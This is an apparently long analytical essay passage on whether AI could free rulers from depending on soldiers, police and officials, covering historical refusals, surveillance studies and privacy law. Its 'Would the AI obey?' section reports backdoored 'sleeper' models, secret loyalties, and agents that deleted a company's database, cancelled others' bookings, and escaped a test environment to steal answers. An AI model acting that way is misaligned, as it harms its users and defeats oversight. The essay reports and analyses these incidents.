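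The crowd was much larger than the authorities had expected. Three local party secretaries had joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in Leipzig, telephoned Egon Krenz in Berlin, who promised to call back. By the time he did, the local leaders had decided to let the march go ahead, and the forces had orders to act only in self-defence.

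A month later, after a party official mistakenly announced that East Germans could travel at once, thousands of people gathered at the Bornholmer Straße crossing in Berlin. Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer in charge of passport control there, repeatedly called his superiors but got no usable instructions. At about half past eleven, he ordered the gate opened on his own authority.

These events support the idea that people can check a ruler by refusing to obey, but in both, a few people in key positions decided the outcome while their superiors dithered. The Soviet Union also kept its more than 300,000 troops in East Germany in their barracks. Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising there in 1953, but in 1989 the government had lost that outside help as well as the obedience of some of its own enforcers.

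In South Korea, the security forces' reluctance gave the legislature time to vote down martial law. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it late on the evening of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff barricaded the doors, and 190 members got in. Shortly after one in the morning, all 190 voted to lift martial law. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he hadn't carried out the order. Yoon denied giving the order.

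When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly to end martial law because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Most of those soldiers moved slowly rather than openly refusing. A delay of two or three hours was enough because the constitution gave the Assembly the power to end martial law. The same delay would have achieved much less in a country with no legislature willing to vote.

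### When they obeyed

In May 1989 the Chinese government ordered troops into Beijing to end the student protests in and around Tiananmen Square. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men against the demonstrators. Seven retired generals signed a letter asking the army to stay out of the city. When the army first tried to enter, crowds blocked the roads, talked to the soldiers and gave them food, and the army withdrew.

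The party tried again about two weeks later. It replaced Xu, whom it later imprisoned for five years, and brought in units from across the country. On the night of 3 June, troops forced their way to the square, killing at least several hundred people and perhaps many more. Xu's old army, under a new commander, was among the units that opened fire.

According to a count that Hong Kong newspapers later attributed to a senior general, about 110 officers seriously breached discipline and 1,400 soldiers dropped their weapons and left. Historians estimate that the operation involved up to 200,000 troops. If both figures are roughly right, less than 1 percent of the force failed to obey. The operation still succeeded, even though that share is several times the 1 in 1,000 assumed above.

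Beijing shows that a ruler with time and a large army can get around soldiers who refuse orders. He can replace commanders, keep soldiers away from the crowd and bring in troops with no ties to the city. Yoon didn't have the two weeks that this took in Beijing, and the East German leadership didn't have a second army it could count on.

People also obey terrible orders when they have a real chance to refuse. In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp, who commanded a German police battalion in occupied Poland, told his men to shoot the Jews of the village of Józefów, and said that any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of some 500 did so at first. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. More men dropped out once the shooting began, but Browning estimates that no more than a fifth of those assigned to shoot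 refused or evaded the killing.

Refusal on moral grounds is therefore a weak and unreliable check. But rulers also have to fear subordinates who want power for themselves. Steven Feldstein, who studies digital repression, told the Human Rights Foundation that from 1945 to the late 1980s autocrats most often lost power through coups by members of their own regimes. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 (68 percent), and popular uprisings removed 32.

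A ruler who replaced his generals with machines would be much safer from coups. Citizens would lose less than the drop in coups suggests, because a general who overthrows a dictator often becomes a dictator himself. Still, a ruler who fears his generals has to keep them satisfied, and this sometimes limits what he can do to everyone else.

### Able subordinates and loyal ones

In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky describes a ruler's trade-off between loyal and competent subordinates. A general who wins wars is well placed to mount a coup, so dictators often prefer mediocre people who would have no power without them. As a result, the state governs badly and can't handle a crisis.

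Ability makes a subordinate dangerous even when it doesn't make him popular. In a 2011 model by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, a plotter asks a dictator's minister for help. A competent minister is better at judging whether the plot will succeed, so he knows when betrayal would pay, while an incompetent one can't tell and may as well stay loyal. So a dictator facing a strong opposition has the most to fear from the people who could help him deal with it.

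AI might let a ruler escape this trade-off by watching his subordinates more closely or by replacing them. Gunitsky distinguishes the two because a monitored official keeps his job and can still refuse to obey.

China has tried monitoring its officials with a system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that the system looked for signs such as a jump in an official's savings or a relative's bid for a government contract. According to Gunitsky, it flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. He writes that this was more than local governments could tolerate, and that they began to abandon the system in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

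If he is right, officials defeated a system designed to control them, which suggests that a ruler needs his subordinates' consent even to monitor them. But Zero Trust was a small trial. The South China Morning Post reported that the system was used in only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country's administrative area, and that most of the officials it caught kept their jobs with a warning or a minor punishment. Meanwhile, the party's human investigators went on punishing officials across the country in very large numbers, so local governments blocked one tool without weakening the centre's overall hold on them.

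Monitoring could also weaken officers' power to check a ruler by refusing orders. A ruler who has software read his officers' messages might identify those likely to be the first to refuse and transfer them before a crisis. Officers would soon learn, as citizens do, to write nothing disloyal, so he would also have to judge them by whom they met and how they spent their money.

AI has gone furthest in replacing people whose work consists only of words and pictures. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) begins with Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, who ran onto the set of the evening news in March 2022 with an anti-war sign. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state network RT, said that a growing number of its anchors were not real people. According to Gunitsky, she was pleased that such anchors "won't get arrested". A channel with artificial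 anchors still needs editors like Ovsyannikova, but they would have no live studio broadcast to interrupt.

Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are still ambitions, and rulers seldom feared that officials who process permits would refuse orders.

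### The last mile

The political scientist Jie (Jason) Lian, who with Anastasopoulos raised the problem of rare targets and false positives, argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that "seeing is not enforcing". AI may show a ruler where his opponents are, but he still relies on people to use force against them, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. The title borrows delivery companies' term for the last stretch to the customer's door, which is often the most expensive.

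As of 2026, rulers still need people for physical enforcement. Iran's government survived the uprising that January because its forces were willing to shoot. Better surveillance might increase a ruler's dependence on such forces, because if software finds ten times as many suspects, someone has to make ten times as many arrests. If the police know that the ruler can't manage without them, they can ask for more in return.

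Lian's argument is weaker for administrative action. When Russia's register bars a man from leaving the country, a border officer looking at a screen enforces the ban, and at an airport with automatic gates there might be no officer. If software had controlled the barrier at Bornholmer Straße, nobody there could have opened it as Jäger did, and it would have stayed shut until someone in Berlin changed the setting. Thousands of people might have climbed over it, and the government would then have needed men willing to shoot them.

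A state can automate most of its dealings with individuals, but it has to send officers when a crowd defies the machines. Those officers can still check the ruler's power by refusing orders, provided a crowd can form. If software blocks each organiser's payments and travel, the officers may never receive an order bad enough to refuse.

### Would a few engineers restrain a ruler?

An automated system still needs people to build, repair and retrain it. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose them. A ruler usually can't judge technical work, so engineers could delay an alert by a few hours, make a recognition system fail on a crucial day or change which threats he hears about, and he might not notice. Gunitsky concludes that the ruler still depends on people, but on a different group.

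Russia already gives tech workers special treatment. After IT specialists began leaving in February 2022, the government offered tech workers subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their firms from taxes. When it mobilised reservists that September, it gave IT workers waivers. Gunitsky reasons that a regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep them all content. This suggests that a ruler depends on more people than the handful who run the system on any given day.

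Engineers are harder to replace than soldiers, which makes them a better check in one respect. Beijing could find another general in two weeks, but a government might need months to find someone who understood a damaged surveillance system. If each of 20 engineers is indispensable, a single refusal stops the plan, and the 2 percent in the first row of the table applies.

In most other respects engineers look like a poorer check. Their loyalty is far easier to buy because there are so few of them. With $100 million a year to spend on loyalty, a ruler could give 10,000 officers $10,000 each, or 20 engineers $5 million each. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors argue that the number of people a ruler depends on also changes how a government treats everyone else. A ruler who depends on a small group can simply pay its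 members, but one who depends on a large group can't afford to bribe them all, so he has to provide things that benefit them jointly, such as roads and fair courts, which benefit other citizens too.

Engineers also rarely meet the people their work harms. The soldier in Seoul faced a woman who asked whether he was ashamed, while an engineer who lowers a decision threshold sees only a longer list of names.

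A ruler can also have engineers watch one another, just as dictators have long kept rival security services. He could have a second team, or another AI model, inspect the first team's changes. This is harder than counting soldiers, but it gives a ruler who doesn't understand computing some control over his engineers.

The Roman example shows that a check on a ruler may not protect citizens. In 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to Didius Julianus, the highest bidder. Emperors had reason to fear their guards, but ordinary Romans gained little from that. Engineers could likewise extract money or help a rival take power while still carrying out every order against citizens. Gunitsky makes a good case that automation won't make a ruler independent, but citizens could still lose the protection they had when the ruler depended on thousands of officers.

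Many governments can't build the most capable models themselves, so they would also depend on foreign companies. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. Gunitsky compares this arrangement to the practice of hiring foreign guards, whom rulers chose because they had no relatives in rival factions. Renting AI may similarly reduce the risk of a palace coup, but it gives a foreign government the means to shut down AI that part of the state relies on.

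### Would the AI obey?

The argument so far depends on AI doing what its controller wants. Forethought warns that someone could give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its owner and the law while working for somebody else. Soldiers may have mixed loyalties too, but a general can ask other people about them. The head of an AI company might order the company's own AI to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would then build it into their successors, and eventually into military systems that had passed every test.

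Researchers have trained models to hide behaviours on a small scale. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's parameters or training data. Both experiments used modest, artificial objectives, and neither shows that anyone could plant a secret plan for a coup in a model.

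A secret loyalty in the system threatens the ruler who buys it as much as anyone else. If he replaces 10,000 officers with 10,000 copies of one model, the copies would probably all obey him or all betray him together, so in the calculation above they are closer to one participant than to 10,000. He could spread the risk by buying models from several companies, but then he would have several suppliers to distrust.

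AI can also go against its controller without being loyal to anyone else. Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan give an example in *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay of September 2026. An agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations, a method the user presumably wouldn't have approved.

Other agents have done far more damage. Schneier and Raghavan write that in April 2026 an agent ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all its backups. In July, OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could hack, with its safety filters switched off and no permitted access to the internet. The model broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It captured security credentials there and carried out thousands of actions over a weekend.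 By Schneier and Raghavan's account, it was trying to steal the test's answers.

A ruler has good reason to worry about how an AI agent would carry out his orders. An agent told to prevent a protest might freeze every bank account in a city, including those of the ruler's supporters, or hide a failure so that it appeared to have met its target. The ruler would need people to supervise the agent, and he would depend on them. A cautious government might keep such agents away from its most important systems for years.

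This kind of disobedience would give citizens little protection. The soldiers in Seoul held back because they doubted their orders, whereas the agents in these incidents went further than their controllers wanted in order to finish a task. If the task were to break up a strike, the strikers might be worse off than if the agent had obeyed exactly. Developers also regard such behaviour as a fault and are trying to remove it. As they succeed, their models will become more useful to any controller, and will refuse to persecute someone only if the developers have also trained them to refuse and the controller can't undo that training.

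## What has happened where states already use these tools?

If AI shifts power towards whoever controls it, countries that adopted surveillance technology early should already show some of the effects. People there should be protesting less, and their governments should be arresting more of their real opponents, spending less on keeping everyone else content, using fewer officers for each arrest, and staying in power longer.

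Three statistical studies test these predictions, two within China and one across the world's dictatorships. None uses data from after 2020, so the studies cover police databases, street cameras, facial recognition and internet censorship, but not language models that can read a person's messages.

### Governments buy these tools when they expect trouble

The effects of surveillance are hard to measure because governments tend to buy it when they feel threatened. Suppose one city has 40 protests in a year and buys facial recognition, while a quieter city has ten and buys nothing. The next year the first city has 30 protests and the second again has ten. The first city still has three times as many protests as the second, but this doesn't show that facial recognition causes protest, because the first city had more protests before it bought the software. Nor does the drop from 40 to 30 show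 that the software prevented ten protests. The 40 may have been an unusually high number that would have fallen anyway, and the city may also have hired more police or settled the dispute behind the protests.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese police buy facial recognition after unrest. Their study, *AI-tocracy*, is separate from the work of the same title on censorship software by Cao, Li and Yue. From nearly three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, they identified 28,023 in which security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The study compared the contracts with 9,267 instances of unrest from 2014 to 2020, recorded in a database compiled automatically from news reports.

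The average prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) had 2.4 such events per quarter. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely a number varies, was 18.5 because a few places had far more unrest than the rest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it more than preparing for it.

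### Did protest fall?

To get round this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which no police force controls. An algorithm searched 18 kinds of weather data for the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The researchers then tested whether weather that usually brings people out had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form, their model is:

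unrest = a × weather + b × AI + c × (weather × AI) + other factors

Here "weather" means the amount of unrest that the weather conditions predict, and "AI" means the number of facial recognition contracts that local security agencies had already signed. Every variable is in standard deviations from its average.

The estimates were about 0.92 for a and −0.23 for c. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, the same weather raised unrest by about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. Where the police had also bought many cameras, the weather's effect was reduced by about half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference.

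The estimate for b was almost zero, so police AI barely changed the amount of unrest in a quarter with average weather. It seems to have limited outbreaks when conditions favoured them, without making cities calmer in general.

Police purchases of AI, unlike the weather, aren't random, so a city that buys a lot of police AI may also have better detectives or more informants. The researchers found that AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't have the same effect, so a general enthusiasm for technology probably doesn't explain the result. Earlier unrest didn't explain it either. The estimate is still rather uncertain. Of the four versions they report, two are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level and two only at the looser 10 percent level.

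Beraja and colleagues also counted contracts, which don't show how the police used the software. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as a threatened boycott. The researchers write that they don't take their findings to mean that AI is the main reason China is stable.

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) looked for a similar pattern across dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. It measured digital repression using experts' ratings of how much each government monitored, censored or shut down social media and the internet. It found that protests of at least 50 people became less likely in the year after a country's digital repression increased.

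In Cambodia, thousands of people protested after a fraudulent election in 2013. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for hostile posts. The number of protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one by 2017. But the government also used brute force against the protesters, so it's unclear how much the digital measures achieved.

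Measuring protests a year later doesn't fully solve the causal problem, because a government might tighten its control of the internet just as a wave of protest is fading. The ratings are also a poor measure of AI. North Korea has the highest score, and Eritrea scores higher than its technical ability would suggest, because a government needs little skill to shut down the internet. The study is fair evidence that controlling communications discourages protest, but Beraja and colleagues provide better evidence about AI, and it supports only a modest effect.

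### More prisoners and slower growth in welfare

Surveillance could also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, considers a ruler who can't tell committed opponents from people with milder grievances. He has to win over the milder group with benefits for everybody, such as welfare and hospitals, so that too few opponents remain for a large protest. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, he can arrest them instead, which is cheaper, and spend less on everyone else.

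Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China built in stages. The first stage linked population databases to identity scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If someone on a police blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to deliver a petition, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them.

In 2006 the government gave awards to about 40 of some 320 prefectures for their work on this stage. Xu assumed that only those prefectures had finished their systems by 2005. He compared how spending changed in counties in those prefectures with how it changed in other counties, so that lasting differences between counties cancelled out. For the second stage, he compared about 660 counties that piloted street cameras with the rest, using records of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017.

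| Outcome | Counties with the system, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Spending on public security | 3.6 to 11.6 percent higher |
| Political prisoners per county each year | 0.08 to 0.10 more, when the average was 0.13 |
| Spending on welfare | About 31 million yuan lower |
| Spending on agriculture | About 10 million yuan lower |
| Spending on education | No clear difference |
| Hospital beds | 2.4 percent fewer |

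The ranges in the table come from two methods that make different assumptions about whether counties already inclined to repression adopted surveillance sooner. Xu describes the rise in political prisoners as almost a doubling. Welfare spending rose less in counties that adopted surveillance than in other counties, so the government didn't necessarily cut anyone's benefits.

These results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. Prefectures that won awards for police databases may have been ambitious in other ways, and the spending data end in 2007, only two years after those prefectures had finished their systems. Spending on public security also included courts and ordinary crime-fighting. Counties that piloted cameras produced about 5 percent less grain and 12 percent less cotton than other counties, relative to their earlier output. Xu takes this as a sign that they had neglected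 farming, but they may have been urbanizing faster, which could also have affected the other results.

The gap in political prisoners closed in 2017. Xu suggests that the authorities may already have arrested most dissidents, which would mean that surveillance had worked, or that people may have learned to hide from the cameras, which would mean that it had stopped working. He can't tell from his data which explanation is right.

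Xu finds that repression increases with surveillance, and so do Frantz and colleagues. Neither study shows that surveillance leads governments to spare more innocent people. Frantz and colleagues considered whether dictators might use digital tools in place of violence, but found that governments with more digital repression also used more torture and imprisonment. In Xinjiang, the police platform helped the authorities intern people on a huge scale.

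The evidence that governments make fewer concessions is weaker, since it comes from one country and rests on slower growth in spending. If Xu is right, though, surveillance will worsen public services for many people who never oppose the government.

### Did police forces shrink?

Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition. A larger share of new recruits went into desk jobs and a smaller share went on patrol. This fits the idea that the software replaces some of the officers who used to look for people in the street, but creates work for those who handle its output.

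These figures measure hiring, however, and a department that recruits fewer people may still be growing. Xu found that counties with new surveillance systems spent more on security. His spending figures come from the first stage of the project and his prisoner figures from the second, which covered different counties and years, so together they don't show that counties got far more political prisoners for a little more money.

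China also still relies on many people outside the police to watch residents. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe how the party merged digital technology with grassroots organisations. In many Chinese cities, the authorities divide neighbourhoods into grids of a few hundred households and assign someone to watch each one. The software has given these people more to report and follow up. So far, the evidence that these tools reduce the need for enforcers is mostly limited to police recruitment.

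### Did the regimes last longer?

Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships with more digital repression tended to last longer, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. The study covered only seventeen years, and regimes rarely collapse, so a real effect could have gone undetected.

There is some reason to expect one. Of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, about a third fell to coups and 16 percent to protests. Between 2001 and 2017, coups caused only about 9 percent of collapses and protests caused 23 percent. A tool that discourages protest therefore counters a threat that has become more important. Coups still matter a great deal to individual rulers, as Svolik's count of leaders showed, because one general can replace another without ending the regime.

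Xu suggests that surveillance may also reduce the danger of a coup, though his study didn't test this. A ruler who stops protests before they begin relies less on soldiers to break them up, so the army has less power over him.

More recent research on China is mixed on whether surveillance keeps its effect. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that digital surveillance deters people from taking part in politics and can spread without much resistance because it is so unobtrusive. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, agree that surveillance makes people more obedient in daily life, because they watch themselves and one another. But they argue that the effect fades as people get used to surveillance and revise their estimate of the risk of disobeying. If they are right, a study of the first few years will overstate what a government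 gains in the long run.

### Russia: finding protesters afterwards

Moscow's metro uses a facial recognition system called Sfera, which the authorities introduced as a modern way to pay fares. It draws on passport records and databases from other public services. Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 the police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters said that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, before any protest had begun. The police also used cameras to find Nikolai Glukhin, a lone protester whose case later reached the European Court of Human Rights.

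In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters.

Cameras have also changed when the police make arrests. On 21 April 2021, supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny marched in many Russian cities. OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks political arrests, counted more than 800 detentions in St Petersburg that day but only about 30 in Moscow. In Moscow, the police instead went to people's homes over the following days.

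This matters for the refusal check because an officer who arrests one person at a flat doesn't face a crowd. Nobody is there to shame him, as the woman in Seoul shamed the soldier, and he doesn't see colleagues hesitate. A ruler can therefore make officers less likely to refuse together without changing how many he uses.

Russia has also continued to rely on mass arrests. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, police detained about 15,000 people at anti-war protests in the first few weeks, by OVD-Info's count. Protests then dwindled, but the government had also introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army. Facial recognition probably helped discourage protesters, although the arrests and the new law would have frightened many of them without it.

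### Iran: a million warnings and a massacre

Iran requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, 22, died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over how she was dressed. Months of protest followed, and security forces killed more than 500 people, according to human rights groups. Many women stopped wearing headscarves, and in April 2023 the police announced they would use cameras to identify them.

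By mid-June, according to police figures published by Amnesty International, the police had sent almost a million text messages warning women they had recorded unveiled in cars, and 133,174 ordering owners to stop using their cars for a set period. They had also confiscated about 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 people to the courts.

The police confiscated about one car for every 500 warnings. Software could send a million messages with little effort, but the police still had to find and remove each car, and courts had to hear each case. A woman who received a warning might reasonably have thought the state was unlikely to do much more to her. However, these numbers cover only two months, and a warning could still frighten people the police never punished.

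The cameras did not restore compliance. Unveiled women became a common sight in Tehran in the following years, even though the authorities added drones and an app that let approved users report women in vehicles. Parliament passed a much harsher dress law, which also called for AI to identify offenders. In December 2024 the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body, stopped the law from taking effect. The government could identify unveiled women but feared how the public would react if it punished them.

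A larger uprising began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike over the collapse of Iran's currency. The protests spread across the country. On 8 January 2026 the government cut off the internet, and over the next two days its forces shot large numbers of protesters. Estimates of the death toll differ by more than a factor of ten.

| Source | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
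| Iranian government, January 2026 | 3,117 | Official count, including members of the security forces |
| Human Rights Activists News Agency, February 2026 | More than 7,000 | Cases it had verified, with more than 11,000 others under review |
| Time magazine, January 2026 | As many as 30,000 on 8 and 9 January alone | Two unnamed health ministry officials |
| Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the government, January 2026 | More than 36,500 | Leaked documents and other accounts |

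The news agency's figure is probably a minimum, because it includes only deaths the agency could check during and after an internet shutdown. The two highest figures may be right, but they rest on anonymous officials and documents that outsiders can't verify.

Iran had spent years building a system to watch its citizens, but it relied on rifles and an internet shutdown when the largest crowds came out. Frantz and colleagues count shutdowns as digital repression in their data, but a shutdown also makes it harder for the state to read people's messages.

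Iran is a good counterexample to the claim that surveillance prevents street protests. It is weaker evidence of what AI could do in a state that had better technology and was more willing to punish people through their bank accounts and licences. And because the cameras were there to enforce a dress code, Iran is only an indirect test of whether surveillance can prevent a revolt over the economy.

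### The United States: more software and more officers

In 2025 the US government began using much more software to find people it wanted to deport. This case differs from the Russian and Iranian ones because the government can lawfully deport people who have no right to be in the country, and many Americans had voted for it to do so. But the case still shows what a large democracy did with its officers when it bought these tools.

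In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations, gave the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help staff choose whom to arrest and follow each case through to deportation. ICE also sought data that other agencies had collected for their own purposes. It asked the tax authority for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, but the tax authority matched and handed over only about 47,000, or 4 percent. A government can find it hard to link records even when it has access to the right databases.

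Some of the data came from outside the federal government. Flock Safety, an American company, sells number-plate cameras to police forces, businesses and residents' associations in more than 6,000 cities. The customers own the data, and Sania and colleagues report that informal sharing has let federal agencies get round state laws that restrict how the data is used. Police are supposed to record why they search the system, but investigators found that many of the reasons were too vague to audit.

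U.S. immigration officers in the field use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. They point the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs for a match. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. According to the technology news site 404 Media, the app gave two different names for one woman whom officers had detained in Oregon. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, calls the app a lawful tool for checking identity and immigration status during operations.

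404 Media reported on a Palantir tool called ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map, opens a file on each person and scores how likely an address is to be current.

ICE was hiring at the same time. In July 2025 Congress gave it about $75 billion over several years, including $45 billion for detention. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that ICE had hired 12,000 officers and agents in less than a year, more than doubling the total from 10,000 to 22,000.

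NBC News reported that ICE had used an AI tool to find applicants with police experience, who could take a shorter training course. The tool wrongly included many people without that experience, in some cases because the word "officer" appeared in their applications.

ICE held about 40,000 people in January 2025 and more than 70,000 a year later. The government said it was concentrating on the "worst of the worst". According to TRAC, a research centre that analyses federal records, nearly three quarters of detainees had no criminal conviction, though some had charges pending. Even with better software, ICE's arrests did not match the government's description of its targets. That may have been a policy choice, since officials were also pressing for many more arrests.

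Arrests per officer may still have risen. We can't tell from the staffing figures, because ICE also borrowed people from the Border Patrol, the FBI and other agencies. But the figures do show that a government with money and a long list of targets may use software to make more arrests, and then hire more people to make them.

Using such a large force also hurt the government politically. In January 2026, about 3,000 federal officers took part in an operation in and around Minneapolis. Officers shot dead two American citizens, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and bystanders filmed both shootings. Large protests followed, and the government ended the operation in February. If the government had instead cancelled licences or stopped payments, bystanders would have had nothing comparable to film.

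### Six systems compared

Sania and colleagues looked for features that help a government rule in an authoritarian way in any kind of state. They followed six systems through ten stages, from the original idea to current use, and recorded features such as merged databases and safeguards that users could ignore. Only some of the six make much use of advanced AI, and all of them pass their results to people.

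| System | Place | What it does | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read number plates | Police officers |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects among passers-by | Police officers |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged welfare applications for possible fraud | Welfare officials |
| Lavender | Gaza | Marked people as suspected militants | Intelligence officers and aircrews |
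| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang | Flags residents as suspicious | Police and local officials |
| Sfera | Moscow | Recognises faces in the metro | Police officers |

No documented case yet shows a state doing without human enforcers. Even Robodebt needed people to pursue its debts, and every state described here still depends on people to arrest, guard or shoot.

Sania and colleagues found no clear division between the features of the systems that democracies and autocracies use, though they had expected one. In Britain, for example, auditors of the facial recognition vans found that police officers had wide freedom to decide when using the technology was proportionate. Systems without central control also carry risks. Thousands of separate customers run Flock Safety's cameras, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible for misuse or to switch the whole network off, whereas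 Russia's rulers can direct Sfera centrally.

The study's design limits what we can conclude from it about how democracies and autocracies differ. The researchers chose systems with enough public information in English, and they looked for features that enable repression, leaving features that restrain it for later work. Two countries could therefore look alike in the comparison even if one had courts and auditors that offset the dangerous features.

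The Amsterdam system suggests that such restraints can matter a great deal. During tests, its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who weren't Dutch or who had non-Western nationalities. The city published pilot results showing that the software performed worse than the existing way of checking applications, and officials cancelled the project. It is the only one of the six that a government is known to have formally shut down.

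## Can laws and courts restrain such a system?

Amsterdam's officials cancelled their own software after seeing the pilot results. Laws and courts matter more when a government wants to keep its system. Legislators and judges made much of the relevant law when watching people was expensive.

### When high costs protected privacy

American police don't need a warrant to follow someone along a public street. For most of the twentieth century this worried few people, because following someone took many officers. In 2014 the privacy researchers Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that a covert pursuit with five cars cost $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker left on a car for four weeks cost 36 cents an hour.

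Reading what the state collected was also expensive. In *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (Dorf on Law), the law professor Michael Dorf writes that ordinary people could take some comfort from the government's inability to pay attention to all their conversations, even if it was recording them. AI removes that comfort even if the law does not change.

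The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a search, and a judge may issue one only for probable cause, roughly a good reason to expect evidence of a crime. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a GPS tracker that police had used to follow a suspect's car for 28 days. Five of the nine justices thought that such long tracking was a search, even on public roads. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that following someone for so long had been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect that nobody was doing it. In effect, these justices wanted the law to limit long tracking because cheap technology had removed the practical limits.

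### Records that companies hold

Under the third-party doctrine, people lose the Fourth Amendment's protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. CCIA, a technology industry association, traces the doctrine to two Supreme Court rulings, one on bank records in 1976 and one on dialled phone numbers in 1979. The 1979 case, *Smith v. Maryland*, concerned the calls of a single robbery suspect. Companies now hold so much information about everybody that the same rule could give the police access to records of most of a person's life.

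In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine by five votes to four. It held that the police carried out a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone location records from wireless carriers. It reasoned that people can hardly live without a phone and that carriers keep these records on everyone, so the police can choose a suspect today and look up where he went last month.

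The US Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police in Virginia had no suspect in a credit union robbery, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones near a place at a certain time. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users within 150 metres of the credit union, then a longer record for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Google's data located a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes.

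The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. The majority rejected both arguments. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that access to such records gives the government a "virtual panopticon", and that it could use them to see who had attended a political rally.

The Supreme Court ruled six to three that a geofence warrant is a search, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), but it left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid. Alito pointed out in dissent that the ruling would probably not help Chatrie, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. Google had moved its location records onto users' devices in 2025, so it could no longer answer such warrants. Many other apps still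 collect location data, and NC Criminal Law expects the ruling to apply to them.

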